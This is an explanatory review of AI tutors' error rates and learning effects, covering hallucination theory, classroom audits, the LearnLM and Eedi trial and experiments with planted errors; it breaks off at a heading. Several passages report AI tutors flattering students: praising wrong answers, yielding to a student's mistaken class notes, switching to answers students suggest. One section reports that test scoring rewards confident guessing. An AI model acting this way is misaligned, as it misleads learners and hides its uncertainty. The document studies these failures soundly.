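# Acceptable error rates for AI tutors and the evidence on what students learn from them

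## What AI tutors do and the two ways they can fail students

An AI tutor is a program built on a large language model that helps a student learn through dialogue, hints or feedback. A large language model is software that is trained on a very large body of text and generates new text in reply to what a user types. Some AI tutors are school products, such as Khanmigo from the education non-profit Khan Academy. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) lists Khanmigo among the systems that already reach millions of students. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT also serves as a tutor when a student uses it for homework.

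Seventy per cent of US teenagers use AI for schoolwork, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026). Fowler's *AI isn't just doing students' homework. It's doing their thinking* reports from the same survey that 63% of those users get answers from the AI and 77% use it for help without getting an answer, so many do both.

An AI tutor can fail these students by telling them something wrong or by doing the work they needed to do themselves.

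### One mistake and four replies

A student solving 3(x + 6) = 30 multiplies only the x by 3, writes 3x + 6 = 30, then subtracts 6 and divides by 3 to get x = 8. The 3 should multiply everything inside the bracket, which gives 3x + 18 = 30 and x = 4. Here are four replies an AI tutor might give.

| Kind of reply | Text of the reply |
|---|---|
| Correct hint | Put 8 back into the original equation. Do you get 30? Then look again at what the 3 multiplies. |
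| Full solution | The 3 multiplies both terms, so 3x + 18 = 30. Subtract 18 from both sides: 3x = 12. Divide by 3: x = 4. |
| Factual error | The 3 multiplies both terms, so 3x + 18 = 30. Move the 18 to the other side: 3x = 48. Divide by 3: x = 16. |
| Diagnostic error | Well done! You undid the addition, then the multiplication, and x = 8 is right. |

A factual error is a false statement, calculation or solution step in the tutor's output. For example, the reply that ends in x = 16 correctly identifies the student's mistake but then makes an algebra error of its own. A diagnostic error is a misjudgement of the student's work, such as praising a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. In a subtler case than the one in the table, a tutor could mark x = 8 as wrong but then tell the student to practise subtraction, which the student did correctly.

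The full solution contains no error of either kind. It also leaves the student nothing to do.

### Hints written in advance

Tutoring software is decades older than language models, and people used to write all its hints beforehand. *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Aleven, 2010) explains how one family of this software, the Cognitive Tutors, works. About 500,000 US students used them each year at the time.

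Developers write the skill into such a tutor as if-then rules. For the equation above, one rule would multiply out the bracket and another would divide both sides by 3. Each time the student enters a step, the software uses its rules to generate every next step they allow and checks whether the student's step is among them. Both 3x + 18 = 30 and x + 6 = 10 would be accepted, but the student's 3x + 6 = 30 would be marked wrong. If the developers foresaw this mistake, they will also have written a faulty rule that reproduces it, with a message that the student then sees. Otherwise, the student learns only that the step is wrong and can ask for a general hint.

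Aleven cites an estimate that all this takes 200 to 300 hours of skilled work for each hour of instruction. Even in simpler systems, writing and entering the hints for a single maths problem takes 11 to 25 minutes (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*). The result is fixed text that an editor can check in full before any student sees it.

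Adak and colleagues point out that a developer can now build a fluent conversational AI tutor from a single prompt. The tutor will respond to mistakes that nobody foresaw, but it composes each reply on the spot, so the student is usually the first person to read it and is badly placed to check it.

### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident false statements to two stages of training. In the first, a model is fitted to a huge collection of text, and the aim is to reproduce the patterns of that text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces some errors even if every sentence in the collection is true. Their argument compares writing with judging. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model to sort them. Then, up to small correction terms:

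error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

Sorting is easy when the text follows a regular pattern, as spelling does, and the bound is then close to zero. Without a pattern, sorting is no better than guessing, with an error rate near one half, and nearly everything the model generates on the subject may be false. In the standard example, strangers' birthdays, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, though it will still spell the months correctly. Good prose is therefore poor evidence that a statement is true, because a model can learn the patterns of writing without learning facts like these.

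Later training reduces such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine it by rewarding guesses. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average if it guesses and nothing if it answers "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests get models that guess. The guesses sound as confident as the models' other answers, so a student couldn't tell from the tone whether x = 16 or x = 4 was right.

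School algebra is full of regular patterns, and a strong current model will seldom get 3(x + 6) = 30 wrong, but judging a student's attempt at it is harder. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2025 with questions about 2,030 images of students' handwritten maths. All of the models did worst on questions about whether and how the student had gone wrong. They were also worse at describing work that contained a mistake than work that didn't. In the four models examined closely, 29% to 35% of the false descriptions of flawed work matched what correct work would have shown, as if a student had expanded 3(x + 6) to 3x + 6 and the model reported 3x + 18. Lucy and colleagues suspect this happens because the models' training material is mostly correct mathematics.

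Noticing a wrong answer is also a different skill from finding the misunderstanding behind it. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models, and the one that was best at spotting mistakes in a mixed set of right and wrong answers was the worst at naming the misconception. *MalruleLib* (2026) also tested whether models could identify misunderstandings, by having them predict a student's next mistake from past ones. For example, our student, who multiplies only the first term, would answer 5(x + 10) = 60 with x = 10 instead of the correct x = 2. The models solved 65.7% of problems correctly but predicted only 40.5% of such wrong answers when they saw the student's earlier answers without the working.

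Agreeableness also causes diagnostic errors. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites the finding that raters prefer replies that agree with them. In an economics example from *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a tutor gave the standard textbook account of the minimum wage. When the student objected that the class notes said the minimum wage had no effect on employment, the tutor replied that the notes were correct for this course. A tutor might also give in to a student who insisted that the teacher's notes gave x = 8.

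### Doing well with help and doing well alone

Assisted performance is how well a student does while the tutor is available, and unassisted performance is how well the student does later without it. The two do not always improve together.

Suppose our student asks for the full solution, copies out x = 4, and does the same with nine more equations. The homework is perfect. In Friday's test the student meets 5(x + 10) = 60, multiplies only the x, and gets 10. A classmate who was given only hints got two homework answers wrong, but had to work out several times what the number outside a bracket multiplies, and gets the correct answer, 2. In this example, full solutions improved the first student's homework but removed the practice. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) describe how a student who hands too much of the thinking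 to a chatbot does less of the active processing that fixes knowledge in memory.

The effect also occurs without AI. Samani and Pan (2021), in *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics*, gave two lecture groups the same homework problems in different orders. One group worked through a topic at a time, while the other switched topic with every problem and so had to work out each time which method applied. Over the first four weeks, the switching group got 69% of its homework right, against 74% for the other group, but it scored 54% against 43% on a surprise test of new and harder problems. The result was the same when the groups swapped. Students tended to think they had learned less from the mixed homework, so neither their impressions nor their homework marks were a good guide to how much they had learned.

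Studies disagree on whether AI help improves how well people later perform without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with an AI assistant averaged 27.3 out of 64 discs on a task, against 21.5 for people without one, but they had no reliable advantage in later rounds without the assistant. Those who did best with help tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31), though this doesn't show that the help was the cause. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises the best-known example of a gain that reversed, a Turkish high school experiment in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students with AI access did better on unassisted tests, both immediately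 and a week later.

Assisted scores can move with learning or against it, so they cannot measure it. From here on, "learning" means unassisted performance, which rules out much of the published evidence. A pooled analysis of 69 studies found that ChatGPT and similar tools had a large benefit for "student learning", but Yan and colleagues argue that this result probably reflects success on the immediate task. Adak and colleagues reviewed about 88 papers on AI tutoring and found 10 that measured learning in real people. Only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the other papers never set out to measure learning, but there is still far less evidence on whether AI tutors teach than the size of the literature suggests.

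### Trials, comparators and effect sizes

A randomised trial assigns students, classes or schools to conditions by chance. Keen students are then no more likely than others to be in the AI group, so researchers can attribute a later difference between the groups to the condition. Pardos and Bhandari, for example, randomly assigned 274 adults to practise algebra or statistics with hints from ChatGPT, with hints from human tutors, or with no hints.

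The comparator is what the student would have had instead of the AI tutor, such as a textbook, older software, a human tutor or nothing. That trial of 274 people had two comparators. The ChatGPT group gained significantly more than the group without hints, but its gains did not differ detectably from those of the group with human hints. A trial of this size could easily miss a modest difference, so the second result does not show that ChatGPT was just as good as a human.

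Studies use different tests, so researchers compare results by dividing the difference between groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores spread. An effect of 0.1 SD moves an average student from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. The 11-point gap on Samani and Pan's first test was 0.40 SD, which would move that student to about the 66th percentile.

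### Two linked questions

An AI tutor can fail students by making more errors than is tolerable, or by leaving them no better at working on their own afterwards than they would have been with the alternative it is compared with. Researchers often study these problems separately, and avoiding one does not guarantee avoiding the other.

A tutor that answered every mistake with a correct full solution would have an error rate of zero, but its students could still do worse on a later test than if they had worked through the problems alone. A tutor that makes errors can still help students. If it has taught a student to put answers back into the equation, the student who reads x = 16 will find that 3(16 + 6) is 66 and reject the answer. Errors that the student accepts as correct are more dangerous. Praise for x = 8 is likely to be one of these, since it gives the student no reason to check. Pardos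 and Bhandari's trial cannot show how much such errors harm learning, because one of the researchers screened out problems with faulty hints before any learner saw them.

The tolerable amount of error therefore depends on how much the tutor teaches. Some error is acceptable if students still end up well ahead of the comparator despite the tutor's mistakes, but even a low error rate is unacceptable if the tutor teaches them nothing. A school also can't assume that the most accurate product will teach well. Adak and colleagues cite work in which tutors tuned to give direct answers scored high on task success and low on teaching quality.

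## Audits of how often AI tutors are wrong

An AI tutor that gets 1% of its messages wrong sounds reliable. But in a session of 20 messages, the chance that every message is right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 0.82. That leaves an 18% chance of at least one error:

1 − 0.99^20 = 0.18

If a tutor's error rate is p per message, the chance of at least one error in a session of n messages is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Conversely, if 43% of a tutor's conversations contain an error and each has ten tutor messages, about 5.5% of the messages are wrong. Both figures describe the same tutor, so an error rate is of little use without its unit, which may be the message, the problem or the conversation.

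The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one error makes the next no more or less likely. Real errors tend to cluster. For example, a tutor that misreads a question may go on misreading it for the rest of the conversation. When errors cluster, the formula overstates how many sessions contain an error, but the students in those sessions get several each.

Auditors also disagree about what to count. Some check only the final answer. Others read the whole dialogue and count every wrong step, and some count confusing feedback as well.

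### Right answers, flawed dialogues

Pardos and Bhandari ran an early audit as part of their trial of ChatGPT's algebra and statistics hints. They had the December 2022 version of ChatGPT 3.5 write worked solutions to 75 textbook problems. Six undergraduates from a team that produces tutoring material checked the solutions. On average they rejected 24 of the 75, or 32%, and in intermediate algebra they rejected 47%. Every rejected solution had wrong working and a wrong answer, but none had a spelling or grammar mistake.

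Pardos and Bhandari then generated ten solutions to each problem and kept the most common answer, a method called majority voting. The error rate fell to between 0% and 2% in the three algebra courses and to 13% in statistics.

Learners who practised with the screened ChatGPT solutions gained 17 percentage points when they retook a short test, compared with 12 points for those given human-written hints and 2 for those given no hints. The ChatGPT group had more room to improve because it started at 44%, compared with 53% and 55% for the other two groups.

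Tutoring involves more than solving problems, and Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Final Answers*, measured how much the rest matters. They gave five OpenAI models 110 college algebra problems from an older rule-based tutoring program, which also supplied the correct answers. The models got 85.5% of the final answers right on average, ranging from 74.5% for GPT-4 to 97.3% for GPT-4o.

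Next, evaluators posed as students and asked each model for help with 30 problems, telling it to guide them without giving the answer. Two reviewers read all 150 dialogues. The final answer was right in 88.6% of them, but only 56.6% were entirely free of error. GPT-4o did best, with 75%. Some dialogues reached the right answer through wrong steps. In others, the model rejected correct work, sometimes only because the student had written it in a different form, such as √4 instead of 2.

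The same reviewers rated 90% of the dialogues as high-quality tutoring, so many dialogues must have combined good teaching with wrong mathematics. Scores for teaching quality are a poor substitute for a count of errors. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared replies by human tutors and seven models to the same student mistakes, and the larger models scored close to the expert tutors. But the score adds up marks for spotting the mistake, locating it, giving guidance and suggesting a next step, so a reply that only half identifies the mistake can make up the lost marks on the other criteria.

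Error counts have a weakness because competent checkers disagree. One of Gupta and colleagues' reviewers passed 22 of the 30 dialogues with the model o1-preview and the other passed 15, so they must have disagreed about at least seven.

Alimardani and Jane (2025), in *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All*, found comparable error rates with real students in another subject. They built SmartTest, a GPT-4 chatbot, and tried it in criminal law classes at the University of Wollongong, Australia, in late 2023. They gave SmartTest hidden instructions containing the questions, an answer guide and a direction to offer hints. They revised these instructions over five rounds of testing and read all 178 conversations for errors, counting wrong information, confusing feedback and any failure to properly correct a wrong or partial answer.

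In the first three rounds, students had to argue whether the prosecution could prove an offence in an invented case. Errors turned up in 43.6%, 53.5% and 39.5% of the conversations. The last two rounds used short-answer questions, and the rate fell to 26.9% and then 6.3%.

Many of the errors that Alimardani and Jane describe are misjudgments of students' answers. SmartTest often praised an incomplete answer and then supplied the missing part, which a student could easily skip after reading "Absolutely correct!" When one student typed "yay" in response to praise, SmartTest treated this as the answer to its next question, about sentence reductions for guilty pleas, and told the student it was right.

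Both of the flawed conversations in the final round involved a question that called for two aims of sentencing, "specific deterrence" and "rehabilitation". When a student began with "rehabilitation" and then added "deterrence", SmartTest accepted the answer as complete. When a student began with "deterrence", it asked for another try or corrected the wording. Alimardani and Jane had tested many possible replies beforehand, but not that order. The round had only 32 conversations, so its error rate depended heavily on what those students happened to type. They point out that each further student who answered in that order would have added about 3 percentage points to the rate.

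### More errors for students who are wrong

AI tutors make more errors with students who make mistakes. The clearest evidence comes from a mock exam in introductory statistics that 70 students at the University of Munich took in January 2024. GPT-4 commented on each answer, using solutions the instructors had supplied. For *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025), one author, who also grades the real exam, read all 2,389 comments, and a second author checked the ones the first had flagged.

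They found errors in 167 comments, or 7%, an average of 2.4 per student. Of these, 137 were in comments on wrong answers. Students gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones, so the error rate was about 11% for comments on wrong answers and under 3% for comments on right ones. The same tutor would therefore have a higher overall error rate in a class that gave more wrong answers.

Herklotz and colleagues divide the errors by how easily a student would notice them. In one exercise, students had to interpret a regression coefficient of 0.3021 that linked household income to holiday spending. Ten correctly wrote that spending rises by 0.3021 euros for each extra euro of income. GPT-4 marked their answers wrong because the supplied solution gave the increase as "30 cents". This error is annoying, but most students would realize that the grading was wrong.

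Another exercise used a variable coded 1 if a household had any children and 0 if not. In 30 comments, GPT-4 treated it as the number of children and explained the result on that basis. A first-term student would have little reason to doubt such an explanation, and Herklotz and colleagues expect errors of this kind to do more lasting damage. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of respondents rated the feedback as useful, so high ratings from students don't guarantee that feedback is accurate.

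A student can also pull the tutor towards a wrong answer by suggesting it. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) measured this effect, known as sycophancy, with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Five OpenAI models answered every question in a neutral form and again with a student's remark added, such as "Is it C?" or "I'm thinking it's either A or D". A program compared the models' answers with the official ones.

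All five models were less accurate when the student suggested a wrong answer and more accurate when the student suggested the right one. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest of the newer models. It answered 68% of questions correctly with neutral wording, and its accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer. In one case, the model gave the correct option, B, a probability of 64% when the question was neutral, but gave C a probability of 99% after the student suggested C.

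The full-sized models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both scored 84% with neutral wording and were less affected by students' suggestions. GPT-4o switched to an option the student had mentioned on 4.4% of questions and GPT-4.1 on 6.2%, against 18.8% for GPT-4.1-nano. Suggestions had the least effect when a model had already put nearly all its probability on one answer. That may explain why stronger models switch less often, although GPT-4.1, the newer of the two large models, switched more often than GPT-4o. Arvin also notes that OpenAI sometimes served the smaller models to people without a subscription, which would include many students.

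The models had to reply with a single letter and had no instructions to act as a tutor, so these figures are not error rates for tutoring. A tutor that works through the problem before replying might be less swayed by a student's wrong idea. Still, the experiment shows that an audit with neutrally worded questions can make a model look safer than it is for a student who has one.

Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTutors*, tested a more recent model, GPT-5-mini, alongside ten older open models. They wrote maths, physics and chemistry requests meant to provoke bad tutoring, and three other language models judged the replies by majority vote. The category closest to factual error covers fabrications, misleading explanations and one-sided claims. In single exchanges, the judges placed 4% of GPT-5-mini's physics replies, 7% of its chemistry replies and 12% of its maths replies in this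 category. The rates for the open models ranged from 14% to 93%.

In conversations of five to eight turns, GPT-5-mini's rates were only 0% to 6%. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the extra context keeps models closer to the facts, but the longer conversations used different requests, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. The benchmark's best-known result is a rise in "pedagogical" harm from 17.7% to 77.8% in longer conversations. This harm refers to students' over-trust, dependence and emotional attachment, so the percentages are not error rates.

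An ordinary student would probably encounter fewer errors, since the requests were designed to provoke them. The judges may also have overcounted or undercounted GPT-5-mini's errors. Two doctoral students checked a sample of the results, but only for three of the open models.

### The LearnLM and Eedi trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports by far the lowest published error rate in this group, from a classroom trial. Google built the model and Eedi runs the maths platform used in the trial, so both had an interest in the result.

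The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. Eedi's questions are multiple-choice, and each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. Pupils who got the first question on a topic wrong received one of two kinds of help, assigned at random. For 91 pupils, it was a hint written in advance for the option they had chosen. The other 74 had a live text chat with a tutor.

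A second random draw assigned each chat either to a human tutor working alone or to a human tutor supervising LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching. In the supervised chats, LearnLM drafted the messages, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced every draft before the pupil saw it. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both kinds of session, and the pupil's screen looked the same in both.

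LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The human tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged and another 2% after editing one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji, for a total of 76.4%. Of all their edits, 44.3% adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept questioning a pupil who had already understood. Another 33.6% made the message clearer, and 19.5% changed its tone.

After the trial, tutors reviewed the edited drafts and found five factual errors, or 0.14% of all messages. At that rate, a session of 20 unreviewed messages would have less than a 3% chance of containing one. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. Another contained a stray foreign word for "triangle". The other three misstated details of the conversation. In one, LearnLM wrote that a pupil had chosen "certain" when the pupil had chosen "impossible".

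This rate would not apply to a tutor that a student uses at home for their own problems. LearnLM's instructions contained the question, the correct answer, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, so the model did not need to solve the problem or work out what had gone wrong.

The five errors are also a minimum, because the later review covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed and missed any errors in messages they approved unchanged. The definition of an error was also narrow. About 310 drafts, or 9% of the total, needed an edit for what the team calls "factual or contextual clarity". Most of these were probably harmless, but Alimardani and Jane counted confusing feedback as an error, and by their standard the rate could have been many times higher.

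The trial also measured learning, after adjusting for how well pupils had done before it began:

| Help after a wrong answer | Right on second try at the same question | Right on any later question on the topic | Right on first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint written in advance | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with human review | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

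The last column is the best measure of learning, because pupils answered that question without help and had not discussed it with the tutor. It measures short-term learning, though, since the analysis included only pupils who went on to the next topic the same day. For comparison, pupils who had needed no help with the previous topic got 69.0% right.

Pupils did 5.5 percentage points better after a LearnLM session than after a session with a human tutor alone. The true difference should lie between −1.4 and 12.4 points with 95% probability (the 95% credible interval). The team estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM sessions were better, but they could have been slightly worse. The advantage over written hints is much more certain, at 10.1 points with an interval from 4.6 to 15.4.

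The trial compared qualified teachers using AI drafts with qualified teachers working without them, so it cannot show how pupils would have done if LearnLM had written to them directly. Every pupil in the chat group could also get both kinds of session, so any long-term effect of one kind would be mixed with that of the other. Some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from the drafts. If they used these when they worked without drafts, the true advantage of the drafts may be larger than 5.5 points.

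### Which rates are out of date

| Audit | Model | Subject | Unit | Checker | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pardos and Bhandari | ChatGPT 3.5, December 2022 version | Algebra, statistics | Worked solution | Six undergraduates | 32% |
| Alimardani and Jane | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Criminal law | Conversation | The chatbot's developers | 6.3% to 53.5% |
| Herklotz and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Statistics | Comment on an answer | Two researchers, one an exam grader | 7% |
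| Gupta and colleagues | Five OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview | College algebra | Dialogue | Two reviewers | 43.4% |
| Arvin | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families | 57 subjects | Multiple-choice question | Program with official answers | 16% to 32% with neutral wording |
| LearnLM Team and Eedi | LearnLM, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash | School maths | Drafted message | Supervising tutors | At least 0.14% |
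| Hazra and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Maths, physics, chemistry | Reply to a provoking request | Three language models | 4% to 12% |

None of these audits covers a model released in 2026, and the strongest current models are far better at mathematics than any in the table. The 32% error rate for worked solutions describes a program from 2022 and no longer holds. It was already out of date when GPT-4o got 107 of Gupta and colleagues' 110 algebra problems right. GPT-4's 74.5% on those problems is also out of date.

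The error rates for whole conversations and for feedback on students' work are also too old to quote as current. It is harder to judge how far these rates have fallen, because progress in these areas has been less steady. GPT-4.1 was easier to sway than GPT-4o, and diagnosis was still the weak point of the 2025 models that Lucy and colleagues tested.

Alimardani and Jane tested whether newer models would have fixed SmartTest. They had six later models write the next reply in five conversations that GPT-4 had handled badly. Each model replied three times to each conversation, and each reply was scored out of 5. On average, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 scored about 2 points higher than GPT-4 had. The reasoning model o3-mini scored only 0.1 points higher, and o1-mini scored 0.7 points lower. Scores also varied between attempts at the same conversation, by as much as 3.5 points for o3-mini. Five conversations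 are too few to rank the models, but these results are a good reason to repeat an audit after changing a tutor's model, even when the new model is supposed to be stronger.

### How developers reduce errors, and what still gets through

The most common safeguard is to give the model an answer key. For the equation 3(x + 6) = 30, a teacher would write down the solution, x = 4, with the steps, and perhaps a note that a student who gets 8 has forgotten to multiply the 6. The software adds these notes and the student's answer to the model's hidden instructions. The model then only has to compare the student's answer with the key and phrase a reply.

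AI tutors can make mistakes even when comparing an answer with a key. When Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4 check other models' answers against the correct ones, it made 25 errors, such as treating 2/4 and 0.5 as different. A key can also give only one valid method when the student has learned two. For the Munich exam's question on the chi-squared statistic, which measures whether two variables are related, the key used a short formula. In 14 comments, GPT-4 printed that formula but then explained the longer method.

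Other errors come from gaps in the answer guide. Alimardani and Jane's guide did not mention that the rules on joint criminal enterprise come from court decisions, not legislation. When a student wrongly named the Crimes Act as the source, SmartTest called the answer a good start.

The more the answer key covers, the less the model has to judge. SmartTest and the Munich platform had to interpret free-text answers. On Eedi, pupils picked one of four options, and people had already written down what each wrong option meant. This difference probably explains much of the gap in error rates, although the audits also used different models and definitions. But people have to write such detailed keys by hand, which is work that language models were supposed to save, and the keys help only with questions prepared in advance.

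In **majority voting**, the software has the model solve the same problem several times, groups the solutions by final answer and keeps one from the largest group. If seven out of ten solutions end in x = 4, two in x = 16 and one in x = 8, the student sees one of those seven.

Voting among repeated attempts works when the model is right more often than it makes any one particular mistake. Suppose it gets a problem right 70% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If the attempts are independent and the software settles ties at random, the most common of ten answers is right 90% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer in the other 60%, voting lowers its accuracy to 27%. Voting therefore corrects occasional mistakes but makes a mistake more frequent if the model already makes it most of the time. The 13% error rate that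 remained in Pardos and Bhandari's statistics problems is what one would expect if ChatGPT made some of its mistakes there consistently.

Voting also requires final answers that a program can compare, so it can be used on solutions to an equation but not on hints or comments on a student's essay. Because it compares only the answers and not the steps, it can still select a solution that reaches x = 4 by bad algebra.

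**Retrieval from course material.** A student may ask a question that has no prepared answer, such as why a 3 outside parentheses multiplies both terms inside. A system with retrieval searches the textbook or lecture notes for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt, with an instruction to answer from them. This should help most with facts that vary between courses, such as definitions or the law of a particular state.

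In SmartTest's fifth round, Alimardani and Jane added general information about each topic to the instructions so that the model would not fall back on its own knowledge when students asked for more detail. The share of conversations with an error fell from 26.9% to 6.3%. However, they had also switched to simpler questions with answers of only a few words, which they think was the likely reason for the fall. The model did not have to search for the added information, because it was short enough to include in full.

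Search adds a source of error because it can return the wrong passage or miss the right one. Even when the model has the right passage, it may use another. One exercise in the Munich exam introduced a new table. Although all the source material was correct, GPT-4 based 34 comments on the information given at the start of that set of exercises instead of the table. Retrieval also does little to help diagnose a student's mistake, because a textbook explains how to expand a bracket but not what the student was thinking.

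A human reviewer can check the tutor's text before students see it, as it is sent, or afterwards. Checking fixed text beforehand takes little time. Pardos and Bhandari needed about 38 seconds to check each worked solution, which any number of students could then use. A conversation can't be checked beforehand because each message depends on what the student has just typed.

In the LearnLM trial, teachers instead checked the model's drafts before pupils saw them. They caught errors that no answer key would have prevented, such as the draft that misreported the pupil's choice. They could also fix problems that weren't errors, such as asking another question when a pupil wanted to move on. In the Wollongong classes, tutors went through the correct answers with everyone after the exercise. This can correct a misunderstanding, provided the student notices that the tutor's answer differs from SmartTest's.

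Live review is expensive, and the obvious way to make it cheaper is to have each teacher supervise more chats. In the LearnLM trial, 82.4% of the tutors chose supporting several pupils at once as the system's most useful feature. A teacher who approves three out of four drafts unchanged has good reason to start reading faster, and the trial did not measure how many chats a tutor could handle before starting to miss errors.

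## Experiments that planted errors to see what they do to learners

When an AI tutor's mistake gets past the answer key and any human reviewer, only the student can catch it. Audits count such mistakes but rarely track what students do with them. Pardos and Bhandari removed the faulty hints before their trial began. To measure the harm, researchers have to let errors through on purpose and compare learners who see them with learners who don't.

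Two teams presented experiments with planted errors at the Learning @ Scale conference in July 2025. One found that people learned more from feedback that was always wrong than from no feedback. The other found that errors cut learners' scores by at least half.

### Feedback that was always wrong

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. All the learners worked through twelve maths problems on three topics. Three groups got feedback written by a language model, with errors in 0% of the messages for one group, 50% for another and 100% for the third. The fourth group got no feedback.

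Learners answered the same two test questions before and after each lesson. The 0% and 100% groups both improved significantly, and by more than the group without feedback. The 100% group also spent longer on the problems and reported more confusion than the group without feedback.

Steinbach and colleagues think learners in the 100% group noticed that something was wrong and thought harder as a result. Learners who received more errors rated their feedback as less accurate, which fits this explanation. A student who reads that 3x + 18 = 30 leads to 3x = 48 may stop, redo the subtraction and understand the step better than someone who skimmed a correct version.

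Older research on worked examples gives the idea some support. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief cite findings that students who study and correct flawed solutions can understand more than students who see only correct ones. But students asked to correct a solution already know it contains a mistake, which students using an AI tutor would have to discover for themselves.

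The gain could also have come from the correct parts of the feedback. The reply that ended in x = 16, for example, correctly explained that the 3 multiplies both terms, which the student had missed. If the platform marked each typed answer right or wrong, as tutoring software of this kind normally does, a learner who followed the bad feedback to x = 16 would have seen immediately that the answer was wrong.

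The result is harder to interpret because the test repeated its questions. Familiarity alone can't explain the result, because the group without feedback also saw every question twice. But a learner who puzzled over a topic for longer might have found a better answer to the repeated question without learning anything more general. A test with new questions would have shown whether learners could use the method elsewhere.

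Steinbach and colleagues report significant gains for the 0% and 100% groups but not for the 50% group, which is hard to explain if errors help by making people think. Perhaps learners soon notice when a tutor is always wrong, but have to judge each message when it is right half the time. The result could also be due to chance. With about 63 learners per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly half an SD between two groups, which is large for a short lesson. The 50% group matters most for practice because real tutors also mix right and wrong messages.

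It is unclear how useful learners found the faulty feedback. Steinbach and colleagues write in their abstract that the 100% group rated its feedback as more useful than the 0% and 50% groups did, but they later write there that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. The second statement is probably correct, since it fits the accuracy ratings and their conclusion that learners' impressions are a poor substitute for measuring what they learn.

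### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and put it in a learning environment like an online course, so that conditions would be closer to ordinary study. For some learners, the chatbot made a specific false statement that the team had written for the topic.

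Tiffany Li describes the set-up in Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot whatever they liked. They could check anything it told them with an online textbook and a search engine. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the team paid a small bonus to encourage them to use it.

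Even so, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for learners whose chatbot made no errors.

The true detection rate may have been somewhat higher than 15%, since a learner could notice an error without pressing the button. But it can't have been much higher, or the scores would not have fallen so far.

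Interviews and surveys suggested why learners missed the errors. Many checked a reply only if it conflicted with something they already knew. That works for an expert, but a beginner knows too little to notice the conflict, and one with a misconception may doubt a correct reply. Others trusted the chatbot over their own judgment because its writing was so fluent. Learners who trusted it less reported its errors more often.

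Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Scores fell most among women and among people who knew little statistics beforehand. The groups listed in the press release differ between the two outcomes, which suggests that missing more errors does not fully explain why some learners lost more marks. These comparisons split a modest sample into small groups, so they are less certain than the overall result.

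Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they can do the work. A student who applies a false rule and gets the problem wrong may well conclude that they are bad at statistics.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence about learning. Li and colleagues call it quasi-experimental, so they had to rely on statistical modelling to separate the effect of errors from other differences between learners. The scores also measure assisted performance, because learners did the practice problems with the chatbot at hand. A learner who lost marks by copying a false rule into three problems might have forgotten it by the next day or believed it for the rest of the course, and the scores can't show which.

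### Why the results differ

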